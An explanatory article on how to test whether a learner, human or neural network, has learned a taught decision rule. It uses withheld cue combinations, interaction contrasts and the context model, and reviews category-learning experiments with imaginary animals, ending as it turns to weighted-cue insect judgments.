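# Testing taught decision rules on new combinations of familiar cues

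## What a test on recombined cues measures

A test on recombined cues measures what someone has learned from an explanation. A teacher explains which features of a case (the cues) matter for a decision and how they combine. The learner practises on some cases, and the tester then presents new ones in which familiar features occur together for the first time. Psychologists developed such tests to study how people sort things into categories, and machine learning researchers use them to study what neural networks learn from their training data. The teacher and the learner may each be a person or an AI system. Some AI systems, for example, are rewarded when their explanations make people's decisions more accurate.

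Imagine a bank that teaches a new clerk which outgoing payments to hold until someone has phoned the customer. The three warning signs are a new payee, a large amount and an overseas account. The clerk should hold any payment with at least two signs and let the rest pass. After a morning's practice, she gets every payment right.

She could have reached her perfect practice score in several ways. She may have learned the rule. She may instead have remembered the practice payments and now give each new payment the same answer as the one it most resembles, which psychologists call exemplar-based responding. She may have learned an item-specific shortcut, which links a whole practice item, or some incidental part of it, to its answer. For example, she may hold every payment to a garage in Leeds because she had to hold one in practice. Or perhaps every payment she had to hold in practice happened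 to go overseas, and she now checks only whether a payment is going overseas.

The usual remedy, testing on items set aside at random before practice, only partly solves the problem. Suppose the bank has 400 old payments, fifty for each of the eight possible combinations of the three signs, and sets aside eighty at random. About forty payments of each combination remain for practice. A clerk who memorises the answer for each combination, without learning how the signs combine, will make no mistakes on the eighty. Real cases vary in more ways, so exact repeats are rarer, but most items set aside at random still closely resemble a practice item with the same answer. A random draw also cannot include any combination that never occurred in the pool.

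A model can score well on validation data and still do worse than chance on a new combination of familiar features. In *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*, Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2022) trained small neural networks to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Some training reviews of one sentiment contained the word "film" and some did not, while no training reviews of the other sentiment contained it. The researchers kept only networks that reached 80% accuracy on validation data, then tested them on the missing combination, reviews of the other sentiment that contained "film". Accuracy fell to 30.1%, where chance is 50%. The networks were not given any explanations, so this result is not evidence about the effect of explanations.

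### Cues, configurations and rules

A cue is a feature of an item that bears on the decision, such as an overseas account on a payment or a phrase in a text. An item's configuration is its full set of feature values, such as new payee, large amount and domestic account. A recombined item is a test item whose feature values all occurred in training, but never together. In *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization*, Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) call the ability to respond correctly to such items "compositional generalization". Compositional rule use is narrower and means that the recipient works out the answer to a new configuration from its cues and the taught way of combining them.

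The cues need not be combined by adding them up, and many fully compositional rules give a cue no fixed weight. In one task that Lippl and Stachenfeld analyse, each item has a context and two features. The first feature determines the category in one context, and the second determines it in the other. Anyone who knows this rule can categorise a pair of features they have never seen together, but their answers can't be described by adding a constant amount for each feature.

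"At least two of three" is a more deceptive case because the rule adds up the signs, but its answer is not a sum of their separate effects. A new payee doesn't change the answer for a small domestic payment, which passes either way, or for a large overseas payment, which already has two signs. It does change the answer for a large domestic payment. *Similarity and rules* (Hahn and Chater, 1998) discusses a rule of the same form, taken from an experiment in which people sorted imaginary animals into Builders and Diggers. If a tester finds that the effect of one cue shifts with the others, that doesn't show that the recipient is breaking the rule, because many rules produce this shift when used correctly.

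### Which combinations to withhold

To control which combinations a recipient meets, the tester needs a list of all of them. A factorial design supplies it: cross every value of one feature with every value of the others, and each resulting combination is a cell. Three signs that are either present or absent give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cells. The tester then withholds some cells from practice and keeps them for the test. For the bank, one possible division is this:

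| New payee | Large amount | Overseas account | Answer under the rule | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | no | pass | practice |
| yes | no | no | pass | practice |
| no | yes | no | pass | practice |
| no | no | yes | pass | test |
| yes | yes | no | hold | test |
| yes | no | yes | hold | practice |
| no | yes | yes | hold | practice |
| yes | yes | yes | hold | practice |

The clerk still sees every feature value during practice. New payees occur in three of the six practice cells and known payees in the other three. Large and small amounts are split the same way, as are overseas and domestic accounts. Only the full combinations in the two test rows are new to her.

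In all six practice cells of the table, "hold if the account is overseas" gives the right answer, so a clerk who follows that one-cue policy scores 100% in practice but gets both test cells wrong. If the tester had withheld only the payment with all three signs, the same clerk would have made two mistakes in practice and then answered the test item correctly. The choice of withheld cells therefore matters more than the number of test items, because even a thousand payments with all three signs would not reveal that she was using the one-cue policy.

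Each test cell in the table also differs from several practice cells in only one feature. A test item that differs from a training item in a single feature is a twin item. Twins are most useful when that one change reverses the answer. For example, the large domestic payment to a new payee differs from the large domestic payment to a known payee only in the payee, but the answer changes from pass to hold. A clerk who answers from memory of the closest practice payment may wrongly pass the payment to the new payee.

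The tester has to judge how many combinations to withhold. Lippl and Stachenfeld built three versions of their context task, with six values for each feature. In the easier versions, they left out combinations that involved only one or two of the values. In the hardest, they left out the entire block in which the two features pointed to different categories in a particular way. Withholding more combinations makes it harder for a recipient to succeed by relying on similar ones it has already seen. But withholding too many may remove every example of some feature value, and the test would then include an unfamiliar cue as well as new combinations.

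An item with a new feature value also tests how the recipient handles something they have never seen. Suppose the bank adds payments in cryptocurrency to the test. If the clerk gets them wrong, she may have no rule, or she may have a good rule but not know whether cryptocurrency counts as "overseas". Success is ambiguous too, as Dasgupta and colleagues show with coloured shapes that have invented names. Green objects are "dax", purple objects are "fep", and shape is irrelevant. The test item is a green circle.

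If a learner has seen only a green diamond, called a "dax", and a purple diamond, called a "fep", a test on a green circle introduces a new shape. The test can't distinguish a learner who follows the rule "green means dax" from one who goes by overall resemblance. Both answer "dax", because the circle shares its colour with the green diamond and shares nothing with the purple one. Adding a purple circle, also a "fep", to the training items makes the green circle a recombined item, since its colour and shape are now both familiar. The rule still gives "dax", and it is easier to find because "fep" now covers both shapes. The learner who goes by resemblance is torn between "dax" and "fep", because the green circle matches the green diamond in colour and the purple circle in shape.

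Neural networks behaved much more like the torn learner. In the film reviews, networks that had never met the word "film" in training got 84% right on reviews that contained it. The 30.1% came from networks that had met the word with only one of the two sentiments. The effect was smaller with photographs. Researchers trained a network to tell men from women, keeping blond men out of the training data, and then tested it on blond men. It classified 60.2% of them correctly when the training data included blond women, and 75.1% when the researchers removed the blond women.

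The extra items also create a correlation between the irrelevant feature and the label, but that correlation alone does not explain the networks' performance on the withheld cell. Dasgupta and colleagues built other training sets with the same correlation but a different spread over the cells, and performance on the withheld cell was much higher. A tester who reports only how strongly two cues correlate in training therefore omits the most important information, the list of cells in the training set.

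### Measuring whether cues add up

Many taught rules concern amounts and not categories: how likely, how dangerous, how expensive. For these a tester wants to know whether the recipient combines two cues in the taught way, and the standard tool is the interaction contrast. An interaction is a case in which the effect of one cue depends on the value of another. Write f(1,1) for the judgement when cues A and B are both present, f(1,0) for A alone, f(0,1) for B alone and f(0,0) for neither. Then

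I = f(1,1) − f(1,0) − f(0,1) + f(0,0).

Suppose a recipient judges items on a scale from 0 to 100, and answers 20 with neither cue, 50 with cue A alone and 40 with cue B alone. Cue A then adds 30 points and cue B adds 20. If the effects add, an item with both cues should receive 20 + 30 + 20 = 70, and the contrast I is 70 − 50 − 40 + 20 = 0. A judgement of 90 would give I = +20, meaning that the cues together raise the judgement by more than the sum of their separate effects. A judgement of 45 would give I = −25.

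Suppose the tester withholds the cell with both cues. The recipient then knows three of the four numbers, and the fourth depends entirely on the value of I. The three practised cells don't determine I, so the recipient has to get it from the explanation or guess.

The guess tends to be zero, at least for one large class of learning systems, and this limits what a tester can conclude from an additive task. Lippl and Stachenfeld studied kernel models, statistical learners whose answer to a new item is a weighted sum of its similarities to the training items. Assuming that similarity depends only on how many components two items share, they proved that the answer to a two-component training item has the form f₁ + f₂ + f₁₂, with one value for each component and one for the specific pair. A pair that never occurred in training has no f₁₂, so the answer is f₁ + f₂. A learner that has no rule and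 only compares new items with old ones can therefore answer 70 for the withheld cell. If the taught rule is additive, an answer of 70 is weak evidence that the recipient used it. An answer of 20 is much better evidence if the teacher explained that the two cues cancel out, because no kernel model of this kind can learn that pattern from the other three cells.

With three or more components, similarity can produce more than sums of single cues, because the models can also use any pair that occurred in training. This means they can in principle solve the context task. But they can still fail on tasks that they could solve, including sums, and Lippl and Stachenfeld found two ways this happens. In what the paper calls a memorization leak, the model partly memorises its training items even while it extracts the correct rule. In shortcut bias, accidental correlations in the training set influence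 the model's answers. Convolutional networks, residual networks and Vision Transformers behaved in line with the theory on tasks of this type. A network that gets a recombined item wrong may therefore still have learned some or all of the rule.

A more serious problem is that I depends on the scale. Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, use an example from driving. On a trip of 100 km, going from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, and going from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14. Both increases are 10 km/h but they save different amounts of time, so there is a clear interaction when the trips are measured in hours and none when they are measured in kilometres per hour.

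The same happens when a tester turns probabilities into log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), as the common method of logistic regression does. If the judgements above are probabilities of 20%, 50%, 40% and 70%, their log-odds are −1.39, 0, −0.41 and 0.85, and the contrast changes from zero to −0.13. A recipient whose cues added perfectly in log-odds would have answered 73% instead of 70%, a difference few experiments could detect. The discrepancy is much larger near the ends of the scale. If the base is 50% and each cue alone brings it to 80%, addition on the probability scale gives an impossible 110%, while addition in log-odds gives 94%, so a recipient who answers 94% would be judged to add the cues only if the tester used log-odds.

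Even the sign of an interaction can change with the scale used to measure it. Rohrer and Arslan, in *Precise Answers to Vague Questions*, simulated a company that offers its staff mentoring to keep them from quitting. Mentoring cut the share who quit from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among those on site. The reduction was much larger on site in percentage points (13.9 against 3.4), but larger among remote workers in log-odds.

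When two factors both have an effect, they must interact on the additive scale, the multiplicative scale, or both. *A Tutorial on Interaction* (VanderWeele and Knol, 2014) illustrates this with a risk of 2% with neither factor, 5% with one, 7% with the other, and 10% with both. The contrast is zero, so the factors don't interact on the additive scale. They do interact on the multiplicative scale, because they multiply the risk by 2.5 and 3.5 separately but by only 5 together, rather than 8.75. Reporting only that "the cues interacted" therefore gives readers little information.

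Loftus (1978) had raised the matter for memory research in *On interpretation of interactions*. Psychologists care about a response probability only as a measure of something underlying it, such as how much a person remembers, and conclusions about interactions depend on how the probability maps onto that quantity. A crossover interaction, however, survives any order-preserving change of scale. If cue A raises the judgement from 20 to 50 when B is absent and lowers it from 40 to 10 when B is present, no such change can make A's effect point the same way in both cases. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such interactions nonremovable, and they found that experimental psychologists were still mostly unaware of the distinction 33 years after Loftus's article.

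If the teacher taught the rule in points, the tester should score it in points, keep the expected answers away from 0 and 100, and also report the result in log-odds. If the tester can choose the rule, one with a crossover is safer.

Rules with a yes-or-no answer fit the same formula, with 1 for hold and 0 for pass. A domestic payment is held only if it has both a new payee and a large amount, so I = 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1. An overseas payment is held if it has either sign, and having both makes no difference, so I = 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. A clerk who has understood "at least two of three" therefore shows equally strong interactions in opposite directions for domestic and overseas payments.

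### Where rule and memory disagree

The claim that someone "just remembered the examples" needs to be precise before anyone can test it. The best-known precise version is the context model, which Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer proposed in 1978. Nosofsky, Kruschke and McKinley (1992), in *Combining Exemplar-Based Category Representations and Connectionist Learning Rules*, set out its two steps. The similarity between a new item x and a remembered item a is a product over features. Each feature on which they match contributes a factor of 1, and each feature m on which they differ contributes a number s_m between 0 and 1:

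s(x, a) = product of s_m over all features on which x and a differ.

The probability of answering "category A" is then the summed similarity of x to all remembered members of A, divided by its summed similarity to everything remembered:

P(A | x) = Σ s(x, a) / [Σ s(x, a) + Σ s(x, b)],

where a runs over the remembered members of A and b over those of B.

Because the feature similarities multiply, overall similarity falls quickly as mismatches increase. With s = 0.2 for every feature, one mismatch gives a similarity of 0.2, two give 0.04 and three give 0.008. A remembered item that differs in one feature therefore counts five times as much as one that differs in two.

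In the bank example, the model has one remembered payment for each practice cell, and the first test case is a large domestic payment to a new payee. Among the held payments, the one with all three signs differs from it in one feature (0.2) and the other two differ in two features each (0.04 + 0.04), for a total of 0.28. Among the passed payments, two differ in one feature (0.2 + 0.2) and one differs in two (0.04), for a total of 0.44. The model's probability of a hold is therefore 0.28 / 0.72, or 39%, although the payment should be held under the rule. For the small overseas payment to a known payee, the two totals are reversed, so the probability of a hold is 61%, although the payment should be passed. If s is the same for all three features, the model favours the wrong decision in both test cells for any value of s between 0 and 1. On the practice cells, with s = 0.2, it is right between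 83% and 94% of the time.

Hahn and Chater describe rule use as a strict match between an item and something more abstract than the item. A payment either meets the condition "at least two signs" or does not, and its other features don't matter. Similarity is a partial match between two equally specific descriptions, and it comes in degrees.

Suppose the tester had withheld only the payment with all three signs. The rule calls for a hold. The context model also predicts a hold, with a probability of 82%, because the three nearest remembered payments are all holds. A correct answer would fit both accounts, so the tester would learn almost nothing from it. The informative items are those for which the rule and the remembered examples give different answers, and the tester can find them by hand before the test.

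The calculations above assume that all features weigh the same, but the context model allows unequal values of s. If s is 0.9 for the account's location, a mismatch there hardly matters, and if it is 0.1 for payee and amount, a mismatch in either matters a lot. With these values, the model gives the large domestic payment to a new payee an 84% chance of a hold, in agreement with the rule. However, it is right only 53% of the time on the four practice cells with one or two signs. Requiring the clerk to reach near-perfect scores before the test is therefore useful, because this version of the model then cannot describe her unless the modeller adds a parameter that turns weak preferences into firm choices.

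Excluding remembered examples does not establish that the learner uses a rule. Hahn and Chater argue that rules and similarity do not exhaust the possibilities, so evidence against one is only limited support for the other. Suppose the clerk compares each new payment with two prototypes, a typical held payment (new payee, large, overseas) and a typical passed payment (known payee, small, domestic), each built from the most frequent value of each feature. She will get both test cells and all the practice cells right. Hahn and Chater point out that "at least two of three", comparison with a prototype, and a single-layer network with a threshold can all produce identical answers.

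It matters little to the bank which of these the clerk has, as long as the policy stays the same. But Hahn and Chater note that the processes differ in how easily they can be modified and in how they behave under noise. If the bank announces that from Monday only payments with all three signs need a call, a clerk who holds the rule in words can change one number. A clerk with two pictures in her head has no equally simple change to make. A tester who cares about the difference could add a policy change like this to the end of the test.

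### Why a recipient may fail without lacking the rule

A wrong answer on a recombined item, which has so far counted against the recipient, has at least four possible causes other than memorised examples. A tester who has not ruled these out cannot attribute the error to memorisation.

The recipient may have forgotten or misremembered the rule. A clerk who recalls "all three" instead of "at least two" is using a rule compositionally, but it is the wrong rule. Hahn and Chater suggest that a misremembered rule should produce errors across whole classes of items, whereas a misremembered example should affect only the answers to similar items. They knew of nobody who had used this contrast in an experiment. The bank can easily use it by mixing practised payments into the test. The "all three" clerk will wrongly pass both the large domestic payment to a new payee and the two practised payments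 with exactly two signs. If her errors stay within the withheld cells, forgetting is a poor explanation. Asking her to write the rule down afterwards is an easy further check, though people can recite a rule they did not follow.

The clerk may not have noticed a cue. If she overlooks that the payee is new, she sees a large domestic payment to a known payee, applies the rule correctly to what she saw, and lets the payment pass. The context model also predicts this as the more likely answer, so the two explanations are easy to confuse. To separate them, the tester can ask the clerk which cues are present in each item and score her decisions against her own list. It is better to ask in a separate round after the decisions, because asking first would prompt her to look for the cues, which is part of what the test requires her to do unaided.

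Some configurations also take more checks than others. Someone applying "at least two of three" can stop after two signs if both are present or both are absent, but has to check the third if they differ. Payments with no signs or all three therefore always take two checks, while payments with one or two signs take 2.67 on average if the order of checking is random. Both withheld cells have one or two signs, so comparing them with all six practice cells mixes the effect of novelty with the effect of extra checking, and time pressure would make this worse. The fair comparison is with the four practice cells that also have one or two signs.

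Finally, the teaching may have left the answer open. Dasgupta and colleagues note that generalization is "always underdetermined by data", and Hahn and Chater add that infinitely many rules fit any finite set of labelled examples. An explanation should remove this ambiguity, but many don't. Suppose the bank's trainer said only that new payees, large amounts and overseas accounts are all suspicious. The six practice payments then fit "at least two signs" and "overseas" equally well, and a clerk who settles on "overseas" has made no reasoning error. The tester can check for this before the experiment by giving a few careful readers the explanation and the practice answers and asking them what should happen to each withheld payment. If they disagree about the large domestic payment to a new payee, the explanation needs another sentence before the tester scores any clerks.

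## An explicit rule for imaginary animals

The Builders and Diggers come from an experiment in S. W. Allen and L. R. Brooks's 1991 paper, *Specializing the operation of an explicit rule*. People were told a rule that had no exceptions. An animal is a Builder if it has at least two of three features: six legs, an angular body and spots. Every other animal is a Digger. People practised the rule on drawings of eight animals and then sorted eight new ones.

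Each new animal was the twin of one practice animal. The two had the same legs, body, neck and tail, but only one had spots. In half of the pairs, called same-answer twins, the spots made no difference to the answer, so a Digger's twin was also a Digger. In the other half, called opposite-answer twins, adding or removing the spots changed the animal's category.

Allen and Brooks found that people sorted the same-answer twins faster, more accurately, or both, according to Thibaut and Gelaes's 2006 paper *Exemplar Effects in the Context of a Categorization Rule*. A person who only applies the rule should find all the twins equally easy, so the practice animals still affected how people used the rule, even though the rule they knew was perfect. Hahn and Chater list the experiment among those that show effects of both rules and similarity. When Allen and Brooks replaced the drawings with written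 lists of features, the difference between the twins disappeared.

### What memory alone would predict

Thibaut and Gelaes list the features of every animal in the set, and the table below gives them for the rule above. The last column shows how often someone who judged only by resemblance to the eight practice animals would give the answer the rule requires.

| Practice animal | Answer | Twin | Twin's answer | Rule's answer from memory alone |
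|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: six legs, round, no spots, short neck, long tail | Digger | 9: spots | Builder | 41% |
| 2: two legs, round, spots, long neck, long tail | Digger | 10: no spots | Digger | 80% |
| 3: six legs, angular, no spots, long neck, long tail | Builder | 11: spots | Builder | 80% |
| 4: two legs, angular, spots, short neck, long tail | Builder | 12: no spots | Digger | 41% |
| 5: two legs, round, no spots, short neck, short tail | Digger | 13: spots | Digger | 62% |
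| 6: six legs, round, spots, long neck, short tail | Builder | 14: no spots | Digger | 41% |
| 7: six legs, angular, spots, short neck, short tail | Builder | 15: no spots | Builder | 62% |
| 8: two legs, angular, no spots, long neck, short tail | Digger | 16: spots | Builder | 41% |

The percentages come from the context model, with similarity multiplied by 0.3 for every mismatch, including mismatches in the neck and tail. For example, animal 9 differs in one feature from its twin among the remembered Diggers, animal 1, which contributes 0.3. Animal 2 differs in two features (0.09), animal 5 in three (0.027) and animal 8 in all five (0.002), so the Diggers total 0.419. Among the Builders, animals 4, 6 and 7 each differ in two features and animal 3 in three, for a total of 0.297. The model's probability of "Builder" for animal 9 is therefore 0.297 / 0.716, or 41%.

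Animal 10's twin, animal 2, belongs to the correct category and contributes 0.3 to the Diggers' total. The other three Diggers each differ from animal 10 in two features and bring the total to 0.570. The Builders' total is only 0.146, so the model answers "Digger" 80% of the time. The rule always gives the correct answer for both animals.

Across all eight twins, the model is right 56% of the time. Resemblance is a poor guide here but slightly better than chance, so paying some attention to it is not entirely unreasonable.

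A perfect score on the twins would be much less informative than it looks, because someone could get every twin right by memorising only the answer to each combination of the three rule features. These features can occur in eight combinations, and all eight occur among the practice animals. For example, animal 9 and practice animal 6 both have six legs, a round body and spots, although animal 6 has a longer neck and a shorter tail. The twins can test only whether the look of a whole animal interferes with a rule that people already have.

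### Two other reasons for the difference

Lacroix, Hélie and Larochelle pointed out at a conference in 2000 that opposite-answer twins could be harder even for people who use the rule and remember no animals. The rule names legs first, then body shape, then spots. If people check the features in that order, and check spots only when legs and body shape point to different answers, then changing the spots reverses the answer only for animals that need the third check. All the opposite-answer twins therefore need a third check, which none of the same-answer twins need.

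The other problem concerns the animals with all three Builder features or none, which Thibaut and Gelaes call prototypes. Like payments with all three signs or none, they never need a third check, and none of their features suggests the wrong category. Prototypes are always in same-answer pairs because changing one feature never changes their category. An animal that had three Builder features, for example, still has two. In the table, the prototypes are practice animals 5 and 7 and twins 10 and 11. Allen and Brooks had noticed this problem themselves.

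Hahn and Chater raise a related problem with all items of this sort. A test item that belongs to one category but resembles a member of another is usually atypical of its own category. A person who compares each item with a typical member of each category, without remembering individual members, might therefore misclassify it too.

Each opposite-answer twin comes from a practice animal that needs just as many checks and is not a prototype either. If the number of checks or the lack of prototypes causes the slower responses and extra errors, participants should also be slower and make more errors on those practice animals than on the rest. If the twins' resemblance to a remembered animal is the cause, the difference should appear only when the twins do. Thibaut and Gelaes therefore required a difference between the twins but none between the practice animals.

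They also changed the rule's order to legs, spots, body, so that the feature that differed between twins came second. Some opposite-answer twins then needed only two checks, so Thibaut and Gelaes compared only animals that needed all three. For the rule in the table, this leaves twins 14 and 16 to compare with twins 13 and 15.

Leaving out the prototype twins makes the comparison fairer, but it also makes an effect of memory harder to detect. On average, the context model gives the rule's answer 71% of the time for the four same-answer twins and 41% for the four opposite-answer twins. Without the prototypes, this 30-point gap shrinks to 21 points. Prototype twins are easy to classify both by the rule and from memory, so excluding them removes some of the memory effect along with the confound.

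### Closer twins and scattered features

In their first experiment, Thibaut and Gelaes tested 24 students at the University of Liège on animals that Regehr and Brooks had drawn for a 1993 study. The students had the rule in front of them on a sheet of paper throughout, so forgetting it cannot explain their errors. They sorted each practice animal five times with feedback, and then each twin without feedback.

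When Thibaut and Gelaes included every animal, they found the familiar difference. Students got 16% of the opposite-answer twins wrong, against 3% of the same-answer twins, and typically took 1,672 milliseconds against 1,370. But the practice animals already differed in much the same way, with 17% errors against 9% and 1,405 milliseconds against 1,214. In the fair comparison, the difference between the twins almost disappeared, with 10% errors against 6% and 1,576 milliseconds against 1,519.

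The practice animals may still have had some influence. Each student gave only two answers of each kind in the fair comparison. The experiment had about an 85% chance of detecting a gap of 20 percentage points in errors, and a much lower chance of detecting a gap of five. Unlike Regehr and Brooks, Thibaut and Gelaes didn't mix the eight practice animals in with the twins during the test. They accept that doing so might have brought the effect back by keeping the practice animals fresh in people's minds.

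Their second experiment produced a very large effect. It used the same practice animals, but their twins now differed from them in body shape instead of spots. In a separate task, ten people saw a practice animal with both of its possible twins for 300 milliseconds and chose the more similar one. They chose the twin with the changed body 76% of the time. An angular body with its corners rounded off still looks like the same animal, whereas spots are conspicuous.

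Twenty students then sorted the new twins. In the fair comparison, they misclassified 45% of the opposite-answer twins and 3% of the same-answer twins, although they could still consult the rule. There was no such difference for the practice animals, so neither the number of checks nor the prototypes can explain the result.

People made many more errors in the second experiment, which counting mismatched features would not have predicted. In both experiments, a twin differs from its practice animal in exactly one feature. Changing the body also brings an opposite-answer twin close to a second practice animal in the correct category. For example, giving animal 1 an angular body makes it match animal 3 in everything except the neck. With a mismatch value of 0.3, the context model gives the rule's answer for these twins 52% to 57% of the time, compared with 41% when the spots change, so it predicts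 fewer errors in the second experiment.

The way the animals were drawn probably explains this. Regehr and Brooks, in *Perceptual manifestations of an analytic structure* (1993), gave each animal its own version of each feature, so two animals with six legs had visibly different legs. A twin shares the drawn legs of its practice animal, but only the description "six legs" with the others. A tester who calculates similarity from a list of features, as in the table above, will therefore overestimate the influence of the other animals and underestimate that of the twin.

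Regehr and Brooks had concluded that the effect depends on whole animals. It appeared when the features formed a distinctive whole, but not when distinctive features failed to form one. It also disappeared when they changed each twin's neck and tail as well as its spots. If they were right, splitting the animals into separate parts should protect people from the influence of the practice animals.

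Thibaut and Gelaes tested this in a third set of experiments by scattering the parts of each animal over the screen, in positions that changed every time. Stripes replaced the absence of spots, because an absence is hard to draw separately. In one version people saw all five features, and in another only the three that mattered for the rule. A third version put those three back together into an animal. The results of all the fair comparisons were as follows:

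| Animals | Feature changed | Errors, same-answer twins | Errors, opposite-answer twins | Time, same-answer twins | Time, opposite-answer twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | Spots | 6% | 10% | 1,519 ms | 1,576 ms |
| Whole | Body shape | 3% | 45% | 1,644 ms | 2,270 ms |
| Scattered, five features | Spots or stripes | 17% | 32% | 1,505 ms | 1,647 ms |
| Scattered, three features | Spots or stripes | 15% | 24% | 1,239 ms | 1,514 ms |
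| Whole, three features | Spots or stripes | 6% | 10% | 1,609 ms | 1,531 ms |

With scattered parts, the twins differed significantly in errors with five features and in time taken with three. Reassembling the three features removed the effect. Thibaut and Gelaes suggest that people who practise on whole animals learn to recognise them as wholes, so only a nearly identical animal reminds them of an old one. People who practise on scattered parts, on their account, remember the parts, so an exact copy of an old pair of legs is enough to bring back the old answer.

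The evidence for scattered parts is much weaker than the evidence for the changed bodies. The effect was significant in errors in one experiment and in time in the other. In both experiments, the gap between the twins was not significantly larger than the gap between the corresponding practice animals. The effect did not appear in a preliminary experiment that always kept each part in the same place.

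Still, these results may explain the findings with written lists. The words "six legs" look much the same whichever animal they describe, so they have no visual detail to remind a reader of a particular earlier list. If people taught a rule with lists of features show no effect of remembered items, we therefore learn little about what would happen with photographs or real cases.

### More practice with the same animals

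Extra practice could protect people from distraction by making the rule quicker and easier to apply, but it could also have the opposite effect by strengthening their memory of the practice animals. G. D. Logan proposed in 1988 that people begin a task by working through a procedure and later retrieve remembered answers, because retrieval is faster. Anderson, Fincham and Douglass (1997), in *The Role of Examples and Rules in the Acquisition of a Cognitive Skill*, found signs of both kinds of learning in people who practised eight rules over several days. They became better at using each rule in the direction they had practised, and also did better on problems they had seen before.

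Thibaut, Gelaes and Murphy (2018), in *Does practice in category learning increase rule use or exemplar use*, put the question to 190 students with the same animals and the same kind of rule, again in view throughout. Some practised on eight animals and others on twenty. One group of each kind had about 40 practice trials and another had 240. Within each of these groups, some students later saw twins with changed spots and others saw twins with changed bodies. Their errors on the twins were:

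| Practice | Changed spots: same answer | Changed spots: opposite answer | Changed body: same answer | Changed body: opposite answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 animals, 5 times each | 2% | 18% | 3% | 47% |
| 8 animals, 30 times each | 1% | 30% | 8% | 60% |
| 20 animals, twice each | 5% | 9% | 3% | 25% |
| 20 animals, 12 times each | 6% | 15% | 6% | 42% |

Students found the opposite-answer twins easier when they had practiced with a greater variety of animals, even when the total number of trials was the same, but harder after more practice with the same animals. After 40 trials, students who had seen twenty animals made about half as many errors on these twins as students who had seen eight. Fast, accurate answers on a few familiar examples therefore don't show that students will apply a rule correctly to lookalikes, and a teacher who wants them to do so should use many different examples.

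Response times support this. By the end of practice, students who had seen eight animals thirty times sorted them in about 0.6 seconds. They were almost always right on same-answer twins but took 1.1 to 1.3 seconds. Hahn and Chater note that researchers often define rule use as equal performance on old and new items. By that standard, these students were no longer relying only on the rule for the animals they knew, although they had it in front of them and were following it correctly.

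The results table in Thibaut and colleagues' paper shows that one group made errors on 60.4% of opposite-answer twins, so that group gave the practice animal's answer more often than the rule's. This contradicts the researchers' statement that errors on these twins never exceeded 50%, which they treat as evidence that people were still using the rule. The rest of the evidence does support continued use of the rule, because a person who only repeated the answer of the most similar practice animal would get every opposite-answer twin wrong.

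Thibaut and colleagues do not think the students were using a simpler rule that worked well enough in practice. Someone who looked only at legs and body shape would face a tie on four of the eight original animals and have to guess. That would produce about 25% errors in practice, and most groups made 10% or fewer.

Thibaut and colleagues also claim that even the most careful students could not ignore the practice animals. Sixty-eight students sorted every opposite-answer twin correctly, but they took longer over them than over same-answer twins (1,685 milliseconds against 1,422). This evidence is weaker than it seems because the paper does not describe removing the prototypes, a few easy animals that could account for most of the 263-millisecond gap. In the first experiment of 2006, the gap was 302 milliseconds with the prototypes and 57 without them.

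The missing control matters less for the twins with changed bodies. After five rounds of practice, the gap in errors for these twins was 42 percentage points in the fair comparison from 2006 and 44 points between the 2018 groups. For the twins with changed spots, the fair comparison found almost no gap, so the larger gaps in 2018 remain open to the old objection.

### Resemblance in irrelevant features

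All these experiments use the rule "at least two of three". Comparison with a prototype gives the same answers as that rule, so people might reasonably attend to similarity when they apply it. Hahn and her co-workers used simpler rules and made similarity useless. They first reported this work in *How Similarity Affects the Ease of Rule Application* (Hahn, Prat-Sala and Pothos, 2002) and extended it in *Exemplar similarity and rule application* (Hahn, Prat-Sala and colleagues, 2010).

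*Ignore Similarity If You Can* (2017) describes two of the 2010 experiments. People learned that an object belongs to category A if it has all three of these features: an upside-down triangle at the sides, a cross in the centre and a curly line at the top. They then saw twelve objects that followed the rule, three times each, and sorted 96 new ones. Half of the new objects followed the rule. Half of those that followed it, and half of those that did not, resembled some of the twelve examples in features that were not part of the rule, such as the shape of the body, so a person who went by resemblance alone would be right half of the time.

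People made few mistakes, between 5% and 9% on average. But among objects that followed the rule, they recognised the ones that resembled an earlier example 62 milliseconds faster than the others. In a second experiment, with feedback after each answer, the advantage was 114 milliseconds and lasted until the final block. Hahn and colleagues conclude that the influence of similar examples is mandatory and outside conscious control. *Ignore Similarity If You Can* cites von Helversen and colleagues in support of the same view.

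The effect persisted under feedback, which is a problem for theories in which people choose whichever method serves them best. The 2017 paper tested one such theory as a computer model. On each trial, the model either checked the rule or searched its memory for a similar example, depending on which had the higher expected value. Without feedback, it came close to the human results when it used memory on 10% of trials. With feedback, it learned that memory led to errors and used it less, so it responded only 34 milliseconds faster to similar objects. People given feedback kept their advantage for similar objects, although they made fewer errors than the group without feedback.

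Similarity thus still affects people who know the rule, but the size of the effect depends heavily on the items. Thibaut and colleagues put the gap in errors at around five percentage points in Hahn's experiments, compared with 20 to 40 or more in the studies by Regehr and Brooks and by Thibaut and Gelaes. Lacroix, Giguère and Larochelle (2005) found a similarly small difference when the same drawn features recurred in many animals, with error rates of 7% on opposite-answer twins and 3% on the practice animals they resembled. People who know the rule make many errors when a new item looks almost exactly like a distinctive old one with the opposite answer. Otherwise they mostly follow the rule, sometimes a little more slowly.

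Even the small delays in Hahn's experiments have another possible cause. The objects that did not resemble the examples had body and antenna shapes absent from the twelve examples. People may have hesitated because those shapes were new, without comparing the object to any remembered example. A tester could separate these two causes by building the dissimilar objects from familiar shapes in new combinations.

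## Judging poisonous insects from weighted cues

The rule for Builders and Diggers weights its three features equally, and people could read it while they sorted. In many decisions, some cues matter more than others, and people have to learn how much each one matters. Peter Juslin, Henrik Olsson and Anna-Carin Olsson studied this situation using an imaginary poisonous insect, the Death Bug, and reported three experiments in *Exemplar effects in categorization and multiple-cue judgment* (2003). Their conference paper, *Cue Abstraction and Exemplars in Multiple-Cue Judgment* (2002), describes the full design.

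The insects have long or short legs, a long or short nose, spots or no spots, and one of two patterns on the rear. Write 1 for the value of each cue that goes with more poison and 0 for the other value. The toxicity, in parts per million, is then

c = 50 + 4C₁ + 3C₂ + 2C₃ + C₄.

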